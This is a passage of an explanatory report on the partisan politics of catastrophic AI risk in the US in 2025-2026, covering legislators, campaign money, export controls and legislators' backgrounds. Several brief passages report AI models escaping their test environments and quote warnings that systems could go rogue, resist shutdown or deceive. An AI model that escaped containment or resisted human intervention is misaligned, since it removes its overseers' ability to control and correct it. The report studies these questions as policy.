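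Democrats used the word "health" in 26% of their tweets and Republicans in 15%, while Republicans wrote more about China, business and national unity. These differences don't necessarily mean that their beliefs differed, because a member could write about any of these topics and still think the virus was very dangerous. But Democrats also sent far more tweets about the virus, which Cranmer sees as an earlier and stronger signal that people should worry. Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021), in *Meaningful messaging*, also found clear party differences in the tone of members' messages about Covid-19.

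The same virus did not divide Canadian politicians in those months. Merkley and colleagues collected tweets from 292 Canadian MPs and read all 1,260 that mentioned Covid-19 up to 28 March. In these tweets, no MP from any party said the danger was exaggerated. In early April they surveyed 2,499 Canadians and found that supporters of the three main national parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the pandemic was, after allowing for ideology and personal characteristics. Ideology mattered somewhat, with consistently left-wing people rating the severity at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and consistently right-wing people rating it at 0.71.

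The two countries differed in many ways, including how badly the virus had hit them by then, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it does show that a sudden danger need not divide parties. The agreement had limits. By early 2022, some Canadian Conservatives, including Pierre Poilievre, who became party leader later that year, were supporting truckers who protested against vaccine mandates. They objected to the government's response, which is different from denying that the virus was dangerous.

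Party positions can also change quickly after they form. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* covers 14,519 tweets about vaccines that 1,984 state and federal legislators sent between February and December 2020. Republicans were more likely to use phrases such as "record time" and to celebrate Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's vaccine programme. A year later, with a Democrat in the White House, many Republican politicians were campaigning against vaccine mandates.

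### Climate change, genetically modified food and nanotechnology

Climate change took much longer to divide Congress. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to use "the White House effect" against the greenhouse effect, and as president he signed the main UN climate treaty in 1992. Only eight Republicans voted for the 2009 bill to cap emissions, which passed the House by 219 votes to 212. In 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which included the largest climate investment in American history. The act also covered taxes and health care, so the vote wasn't a pure test of how the parties divide on climate.

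Merkley and colleagues cite substantial evidence that divisions among political leaders polarized American attitudes to climate science. The conflict probably developed slowly because the costs of climate policy also emerged slowly. A general promise to protect the climate has little cost for anyone, but a limit on emissions threatens particular companies and regions, which then have a strong reason to find political allies.

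Genetically modified (GM) food has been sold in the United States since the 1990s and has had many angry critics, but it has not divided the parties much. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health than other food. That year Congress required national labelling and overrode a stricter Vermont law. The bill passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117. Republicans held too few seats to supply all those votes, so at least nine senators from outside the party and at least 59 House Democrats must have voted yes. One likely reason is that farmers and food companies had allies in both parties, so neither party had much to gain from making GM food a campaign issue.

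Researchers tried to anticipate a division over nanotechnology, which involves making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) describe an online experiment they ran in December 2006 with 1,862 Americans, over 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one on possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.

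Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit. They had also answered questions about their values. "Individualists" dislike limits on markets and private choice, while "communitarians" distrust the pursuit of self-interest. "Hierarchical" people are comfortable with authority and rank, and "egalitarians" are not.

| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
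|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

Balanced information pushed people with different values apart. Hierarchical individualists scored slightly below egalitarian communitarians without the information but 0.24 points above them with it. Republicans and Democrats also moved in opposite directions, but the change in the gap between them was not statistically significant.

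These are small differences on a four-point scale, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. They also compared separate groups instead of measuring the same people's opinions before and after. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that people will agree about a technology once they hear the facts. It included no party cues, which may be why party mattered so little. Braman and colleagues thought nanotechnology might go the way of nuclear power, but said this was not inevitable. Nearly two decades later, nanotechnology still isn't a regular subject of party conflict.

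People who learn about a technology first may also be a poor guide to what everyone else will think. Among people already familiar with nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) quotes Kahan's explanation that technology enthusiasts tend to hear about new technologies first. Legislators who took an early interest in AI may be just as unrepresentative.

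Until at least 2023, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democrats were. This experiment would predict the opposite, since it suggests that people who favour free markets worry less about new technology. Republicans may have been more worried because many conservatives don't see AI companies as ordinary businesses, or because people are thinking about jobs and children rather than markets.

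### How long can an issue stay open?

The table puts the cases in order of how quickly the American parties divided.

| Issue | When the parties divided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Within about four weeks | Wording of tweets from Congress |
| Desegregation | Senate from 1959, voters from about 1963 | Roll calls and surveys |
| Abortion | Gradually after 1973, very widely by the late 1980s | Roll calls |
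| Climate change | Over about 20 years from 1988 | Presidential positions and roll calls |
| GM food | Little division by 2016 | Survey and vote totals |
| Nanotechnology | No lasting division | Experiment in 2006 |

The dates aren't strictly comparable, because politicians can change how they write in a day, while replacing a large share of Congress takes several elections. Researchers also write more about issues that divided the parties, so a list like this probably makes division look more common than it is.

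Even so, an issue's age doesn't reliably predict how soon a party line will form. GM food had no firm party line for two decades, while the parties' messages about Covid-19 diverged almost at once. The pace seems to depend more on whether leaders can gain from disagreeing and how soon a policy imposes costs on people who can organise against it. Covid-19 met both conditions from the start, since it arrived in an election year and the response closed businesses.

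State legislatures have gone at least seven years since the Idaho law without settling into party lines on AI in general. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reports that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI in 2026. The political scientist David Primo told the station that big technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right".

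That may get harder as Congress pays more attention to AI. In *National Policies, Agendas, and Polarization in American State Legislatures*, Garlick studied roll calls in 25 states from 2011 to 2014, using lobbying records to identify which policies were also before Congress. State legislators divided more by party on those policies than on purely local ones. This may be partly because divisive issues are more likely to become national. But Garlick also suggests that party leaders schedule votes on well-known national issues to build their party's brand, and that members use them to raise their own profiles.

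A few more years of vague agreement on catastrophic AI risk would therefore not protect the issue from a sudden partisan split. A serious AI accident might not unite the parties either. Canadian and American politicians both faced COVID-19 in March 2020, but only the Canadians gave the public much the same message across party lines.

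## What is pulling AI risk into party conflict, and what is holding it back?

President Donald Trump is doing more than anyone to turn AI risk into a party issue in the United States. He has told Republicans that the danger is a hoax, and his allies are attacking people who warn about it. But both parties are divided internally, the biggest political donors on AI gave to both, and Trump's administration has forced an AI company to withdraw its best models.

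### The White House

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested that big companies were asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain's Labour government also refused, so the position wasn't purely conservative.

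It's hard to show that any of this changed legislators' minds. Less than five months after Vance's speech, all but one Senate Republican voted to let states keep regulating AI. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Republican leaders twice tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to must-pass bills. Trump then signed an order telling David Sacks, his AI adviser and an investor in AI companies, to help draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress.

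Trump's message became much blunter in September 2026. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call. In a post that Solender quotes, he compared the idea of AI destroying humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes this as recasting the safety debate in personal terms. For a Republican, the comparison makes worrying about AI look like siding with Trump's accusers.

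The cue seems to have worked. The next day, Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* that some Republicans in Congress were following Trump's lead. Senator Ted Cruz warned about AI's dangers shortly before Trump's posts, then attacked AI companies' motives shortly after them. But Cruz also kept negotiating a safety bill, so he may not have changed his views.

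More than a dozen other Republicans ignored the cue and told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). They make up only about 5% of the Republicans in Congress, though MS NOW probably did not ask them all. The word "risks" is also vague enough to cover both hacking and extinction.

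### The China argument

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason for leaving AI companies alone. He told reporters that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". Trump made a similar point, writing that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

The argument has three premises: safety rules would slow American companies, China wouldn't slow down in return, and losing the lead would be worse than the danger the rules prevent. A legislator can accept the first two and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%, but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 30% to 40%. If C is the harm from a catastrophe and L is the harm from losing the lead, the law is worth passing when:

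0.01 × C > 0.10 × L

In this invented case, the catastrophe has to be more than ten times as bad as losing the lead. A legislator thinking of human extinction will probably believe it is, while one thinking of a very damaging cyberattack may not, even if both accept every probability in the example. The China argument can therefore divide people who agree about how likely a catastrophe is.

Its weakest point is the assumption that all rules slow companies down a lot. Johnson was talking about a moratorium, but most of the bills before Congress would require testing or safety plans, which would delay them far less. China has also required security reviews of many public chatbots since 2023, though mainly to control political content. And if an American company lost control of a powerful model, being ahead of China wouldn't help much.

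Democrats also cite competition with China. Senator John Hickenlooper wants to race China and regulate frontier models at the same time. But in the January 2026 project that scored members' public statements, the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China. This suggests that competition with China adds to the party difference mostly by giving Republicans a reason to oppose rules without denying the danger.

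### Is the industry on one party's side?

Some of the AI industry is clearly close to the Republicans. Sacks has a role in the White House, and Toscano and Stone note that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published its own plan for federal AI law shortly after Trump's order.

Anthropic is on much worse terms with the president. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Trump's allies have opened a "new front" against the company and against safety advocates linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A Republican who wants to attack "the AI industry" can therefore attack Anthropic without criticising the president's friends. If this continues, the dispute between AI companies could become partisan.

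The industry's campaign money hasn't followed party lines as closely. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

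Curi reports that by mid-October Leading the Future had supported more than 25 Republicans and more than 15 Democrats. It leaned Republican but had good reason to keep allies in both parties. The group noted that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. If the Democrats became the anti-AI party, the industry would be in trouble whenever they won.

### What the money bought in 2026

The most expensive fight took place inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

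Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, a legislator who wrote a frontier AI law. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and wasn't obviously much friendlier to Leading the Future's cause.

The table adds the larger sums of AI money in competitive general-election races, based mainly on *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of that money went toward the preceding primaries. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from both networks.

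| Race | Spender and target | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | over $8.1m | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | about $15m | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's allies, for Darline Graham (Rep.) | $4.1m–$4.8m | Democrat won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (Rep.) | just over $1m | Democrat won |
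| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Rep.) | $960,000 | Democrat won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (Rep.) | $810,000 | Democrat won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, against Laurie Buckhout (Rep.) | $612,000 | Democrat won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for Buckhout | $509,000 | Democrat won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Rep.) | $600,000 | Democrat won |
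| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Rep.) | $263,000 | Republican won |

AI groups backed a Republican in eight of the competitive races on White's list, including two smaller efforts in Iowa and Kansas, and seven of the eight lost. But Republicans in close races were losing with or without help from AI groups. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Marques had money from the pro-safety side and also lost. These results therefore don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

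Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also think AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same about government corruption and the cost of living.

Campaign money can influence legislators even when it doesn't win seats, because they may keep quiet for fear of a rich opponent. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donated to pro-safety candidates in both parties, told Curi that he wanted to prevent this. His worry was reasonable, since several Democrats had asked the journalist Anusha Mathur not to list them as critics of AI, and campaign money is one likely reason.

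By autumn there was less reason to fear the networks' spending. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. White argues that such donations mainly buy goodwill and improve a group's win rate. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

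Groups and individual donors who favour regulation also put money into Democratic and Republican races. Curi reports a total of $48 million, which may overlap with the super PAC figures. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, wants Democrats to take up AI "boldly" because Republican leaders are at odds with most Americans on it. Her group has also opposed some Democrats, and others in the party complain that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

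### Data centres and party advertising

Data centres may do more than the super PACs to make AI a partisan issue. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. On the other side, the Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

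*Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites polling in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres, although Trump treats the backlash against AI as a Democratic invention. A Republican member of Congress with a data centre planned nearby has a strong local reason not to repeat Trump's claim.

These arguments are about electricity bills, water and land rather than catastrophic risk. But if voters come to see the Democrats as the party that stands up to AI companies, Republicans may resist bills on catastrophic risk that they associate with the same campaign.

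### Divisions among Republicans

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known opponent of the AI industry among Senate Republicans. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cites a Politico report that his "populist push" was exposing a schism over Trump's hands-off approach. Hawley argues that AI is working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich elite. His argument is mainly about power and jobs, but his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the government test models for loss of control.

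Hawley's kind of populism appeals to Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Raw Story reported in September that many Republicans seemed to trust AI itself but deeply distrust the firms that build it. This distrust can lead one senator to conclude that government should inspect the companies' models, and another to conclude that the companies invented the danger to get rules that suit them.

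Family-policy groups have given the populists some organised support. The conservative Institute for Family Studies opposes preemption and worries about chatbots that befriend children. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the 2025 moratorium, has since written a large federal AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The title suggests she wanted to regulate AI without appearing to oppose the president.

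The administration isn't united either. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a quiet split over whether to rein in AI, even as Trump said warnings of human extinction didn't worry him. Republican legislators who want rules may therefore have sympathisers in the White House.

### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Sanders and his allies want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Many others support much milder rules or try not to look hostile to AI, partly because they want the investment and jobs.

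Lori Trahan's Frontier Act, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, shows the difficulty. It would make large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates dislike it for that reason, Roll Call reports. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, nevertheless pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. (Toscano and Stone describe Obernolte as close to the industry, which may make her critics more suspicious.)

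After the September warnings, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Representative Ted Lieu of California proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Solender found wide support for the idea, but some members were annoyed that it might take work away from their own committees. The anonymous senior Democrat who doubted the warnings supported it because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI.

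These disagreements make a party line slower to form, because a leader who picks one plan will upset colleagues who prefer another. Roll Call concluded in mid-September that neither party had united behind a plan for AI. Democrats were mostly arguing about which rules to pass, while many Republicans were still arguing about whether to pass any.

### Alliances between left and right

On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. They agree on very little else. Trahan also spoke there and said her bill should "just be the start".

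The next day, advocacy groups sent the Senate a joint letter, which required more agreement than a shared platform because the signatories had to agree on a text. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter, which warned that frontier AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The organisations included the IFS, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and several AI safety groups. Bores signed as an individual, three months after losing his primary.

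The letter is good evidence that a conservative family-policy group can endorse the strongest version of the warning. It's weaker evidence of a broad alliance, because the IFS was the only prominent conservative organisation on the list. There's no sign that the letter changed any senator's position, and the main Senate talks stalled within two weeks.

The IFS has tried to persuade Republicans that accelerating AI will cost them votes. In January 2026 it published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Michigan and five Republican states. The survey included an experiment in which each person read about one candidate. A random draw decided whether the candidate was the local Democrat or Republican, and which of these positions the candidate supported:

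- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting states' power to regulate AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres

Each person then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely". Because the draw was random, differences in these scores beyond chance reflect the position and the party, not who answered.

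Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about limiting state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed candidates who supported doing so. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* concludes that accelerating AI is "a political loser" for Republicans, particularly in states that lean Republican.

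That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. People are bad at predicting what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, and a real Republican who supports preemption also has positions on taxes, immigration and abortion. Protecting children is an unusually popular cause, so support for it doesn't show that voters want rules about catastrophic risk.

In another part of the survey, about 69% of voters supported major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% did if one gave instructions to a terrorist. Support in the Republican states was usually a little above the national figure. The IFS, which ran the survey, had already campaigned against preemption, so it wasn't neutral, but its questions on liability look fair. Republican legislators who already want rules can use the results to argue that their voters would accept regulation.

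### A Republican government restricts frontier models

While Trump was opposing new laws, his administration was finding other ways to control the most capable models, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to the order, this did not create a licensing requirement.

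But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the government stop a company from supplying a technology to foreigners without permission. The models returned on 1 July. According to a caption in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

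Trump's critics could see the action against Anthropic as punishment for a company he dislikes. But the request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about powerful models, as does the fact that extra safeguards were enough to get the controls lifted. Both motives could have played a part. It's hard to know because the system is informal, so officials don't have to publish a standard or apply it equally to everyone.

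These actions make it hard to describe the Republican position as simply anti-regulation. In the same September post that dismissed guardrails, Trump boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A Republican who follows his lead can accept that the president should be able to stop a dangerous model and still oppose a law requiring him to do so.

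Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, "which is good", and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Trahan wants the Commerce Department to do the work "out in the open", rather than have it hidden within the national security agencies. Both would make testing a regular public duty instead of a power that depends on the president. The Senate draft from Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would also have given the government a legal power to block unsafe models. Three months before the draft, the government had used export controls to much the same effect.

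This could reduce party conflict, because Republicans who have accepted the president's intervention will find it harder to argue that government should never hold back a model. It could also create a new conflict over who holds that power. Democrats may not want to give Trump wide discretion over AI companies, and Republicans may feel the same about the next Democratic president.

### What the September resignation changed

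Jacob Coxon's resignation tested all these forces at once. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. Solender reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in the company when he left. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

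Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, explains that this resignation was different because important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction from AI "could happen in the next few years". The chief executives of leading AI companies then drew more attention by calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Members of Congress could also point to incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped their test environments.

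Some of the immediate effects were bipartisan. Within a week, Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus also wanted to work on a federal framework.

Coxon's resignation made Thune and Klobuchar's talks more urgent but didn't start them. The two senators had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress and were building on it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore overstates Coxon's role when it credits him with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill.

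The warnings also gave Trump something to attack, and he published his "hoax" posts within a week of Coxon's. At the Senate Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September, when the subject was widely covered in the news, several senators said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth.

The shock led more members of both parties to express concern publicly, but it also moved the parties' public positions further apart, because Democrats responded in much larger numbers and the Republican leadership took the opposite side. The approaching election may have widened the gap.

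Solender notes that crises often help the parties work together. After the Covid-19 pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns with votes from both parties. But Joe Biden supported and signed those laws. In September 2026, Republicans who wanted to respond to the warnings had to go against the wishes of a president from their own party.

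## Do technical training and data-protection work shape legislators' positions more than party?

Background seems to influence which AI dangers legislators work on and who writes the bills, but there is little sign that it outweighs party when they choose a remedy. Technically trained Democrats in Congress warn of catastrophe, but so do many Democrats without that training. The Republican with the most AI training played down the danger for years before co-writing a bill to reduce it. Legislators who came to AI from data protection (the law on how organisations may use personal information) have mostly written about discrimination and consumer rights.

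### Why background might matter

When members of a House subcommittee discussed AI in April 2026, some of their worries closely matched their districts and careers. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat who represents many federal workers in northern Virginia, feared that those workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). John McGuire, a Virginia Republican and former Navy SEAL, worried that a model's moral conclusions could stop the American military from using lethal force.

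In *Personal roots of representation*, Burden found similar effects in how members of Congress handled tobacco regulation, school choice, and religion and bioethics. Their own values, experiences and interests could matter as much as the factors usually used to explain their decisions. These personal factors mattered more when members took the initiative rather than reacting to others, when the issue was specific, and when they were defending the status quo.

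We should expect legislators' backgrounds to influence who writes AI bills more than who votes for them, because writing a bill takes initiative, while a floor vote is a reaction to someone else's bill. But a frontier AI law would challenge the status quo, and Burden's results suggest that personal background has a weaker effect in such cases.

Members may also rely on their own experience because they don't know what voters want, as *From Cradle to Congress* argues. This seems likely for frontier AI, since few voters have told their representatives how the government should test AI models.

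*Do Local Roots Impact Washington Behaviors* gives an example of background affecting some behaviour but not votes. It compares members of Congress from 1789 to 2020 who were born near their districts with those born elsewhere. Members born nearby were about as loyal to their party in roll-call votes, but attracted a larger share of cosponsors from the other party. A computing degree is very different from a birthplace, but it could plausibly have a similar effect.

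A technical background (a degree or working career in computing, engineering, mathematics or natural science) could help a legislator judge what AI companies say about their models. It could also make colleagues listen to that legislator. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, said in a 2023 Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald that members often look to colleagues they trust as experts. Senators looked to Bill Nelson, a former astronaut, on space policy.

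Earlier work can also give legislators contacts and committee posts. James Maroney, a Democrat who wrote Connecticut's privacy law, is the Senate chair of the state legislative committee that approved both a privacy bill and an AI bill in March 2026. Contacts sometimes come with a financial interest. In the January 2026 Lords debate on superintelligence, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones declared that he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation, according to Parallel Parliament.

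### Do those who know the technology fear it?

The January 2026 project on members' statements concluded that "those who know the technology fear it". It based this on three Democrats with some technical background who were among the members most concerned about AI safety: Bill Foster of Illinois, Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

Testing this claim also requires counting the technically trained members who were not worried and the worried members who had no training. The project's list of 21 members who take human-level AI seriously allows a rough check. Three others on the list have science or engineering degrees: Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat (mechanical engineering), Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican (engineering), and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican (biology). The table shows how many members in each group also worried about safety, according to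 the project's notes.

| | Technical degree, or studying for one | No technical degree |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Bernie Sanders | 4 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Republicans | 0 of 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Both groups | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

On this list, members with technical training were no more likely to worry than the others. Party made a much bigger difference: 91% of the Democratic group were worried, compared with 40% of the Republicans. But the list has only 21 members, and counting Westerman, who said humankind might have been better off without AI, as worried would change the results. Six of the 21 have technical training, probably a larger share than in Congress as a whole, so training may also help members take human-level AI seriously.

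Foster's concern clearly draws on his training. He is a physicist who programmed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, at the Fermilab particle physics laboratory in the 1990s. He has said he became much more worried over five years because he sees an analogy between how AI develops and how living things evolve. He pointed out that many of the strategies evolution produced are deceptive. A legislator without technical training could repeat this argument but would find it harder to judge whether the analogy holds.

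Lieu studied computer science at Stanford and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". When he introduced a kill-switch bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, he said he understood AI's possibilities "as a computer science major", according to Lieu's office. He warned that powerful systems could "go rogue" or resist human intervention, and wanted the federal government to have clear authority to shut them down. Moran, a lawyer, used milder terms, saying AI should keep advancing as long as humans can control it.

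Beyer began studying for a master's degree in machine learning while he was in Congress. He has argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserves attention. That argument depends on how bad extinction would be, and making it doesn't require knowing how to train a neural network. His interest in AI may also have led to the training rather than the other way round.

A technical background may make it easier to write a frontier AI bill, but it isn't necessary. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, is a lawyer. Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who co-wrote the RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir. He later signed a letter describing the risks of frontier AI as "plausibly existential".

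### Jay Obernolte's change of emphasis

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the legislator hardest to reconcile with the claim that technical knowledge makes people fear AI. He studied engineering and computer science at Caltech, then took a master's degree in AI at UCLA, where he worked on language processing and computer vision. According to the Press Herald, he was heading for a doctorate but started a company instead after *NFL '95*, a video game he had programmed, became a hit.

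In the 2023 article, Obernolte said he was more worried about data privacy, market power and AI's ability to influence people than about "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He compared chatbots to parrots and opposed a pause in development. He also argued that Congress couldn't write good rules until it had clearly defined the dangers.

His approach to regulation also reflected his training. UC Riverside (2026) reports that in a May 2026 interview he distinguished between systems that always give the same output for the same input and systems that don't, and argued that rules should focus on outcomes rather than tools. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes his plan to have existing agencies oversee AI in their own sectors, as the Food and Drug Administration already does for medical devices. This plan suits risks such as a bad diagnosis, but no sector regulator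 is responsible for a model that escapes from a laboratory before it is sold.

By July 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte was saying that his own bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists duties that increase with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

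He may have changed his mind in response to better models, as one would hope an expert would. But he also had a political reason to emphasise catastrophe. He wanted one federal standard to replace state laws and, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, had tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on. Rules on catastrophic risk could have been one of the concessions needed to get that support. Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, used almost the same words about catastrophe in the press release, although her background isn't technical.

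Erin Houchin of Indiana, another Republican without technical training, gave the most concrete warning in that release. She pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Members don't need a computing degree to understand an incident like that, so training may matter less as the evidence becomes easier to see.

Obernolte and Lieu still disagree about remedies. In 2023 Lieu wanted a new agency for AI, while Obernolte thought Congress should write the rules and leave agencies to fill in the details. In 2026 Lieu praised Obernolte's draft but objected to its three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Lieu's office. Their shared training made it easier to discuss AI, but it didn't remove the usual party difference over how much power to give government.

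### What the officials survey found on education

The survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues included far more people than any group of technically trained legislators, but it measured their level of education and not their field of study. A graduate degree in the data could be in computing, law or music.

Officials with more education expected more surveillance and more improvement in transport and infrastructure. They were less worried that AI would make a great-power war more likely, the question most closely related to catastrophe. Education was therefore not associated with greater worry about AI in general.

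Education predicted policy views much less well than party did. It made a significant difference on only one of the 15 proposals, stricter data-privacy rules, which was also one of the two that party did not predict. Hatz and colleagues estimate that each step up in education added about 0.12 points of support on a scale from −2 to 2. A high-school graduate and someone with a graduate degree are five steps apart on the study's seven-level education scale, so if the steps are equal, the expected difference between them is about 0.6 points. That is nearly as large as the party difference on whether government should regulate AI at all.

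### From privacy law to AI law

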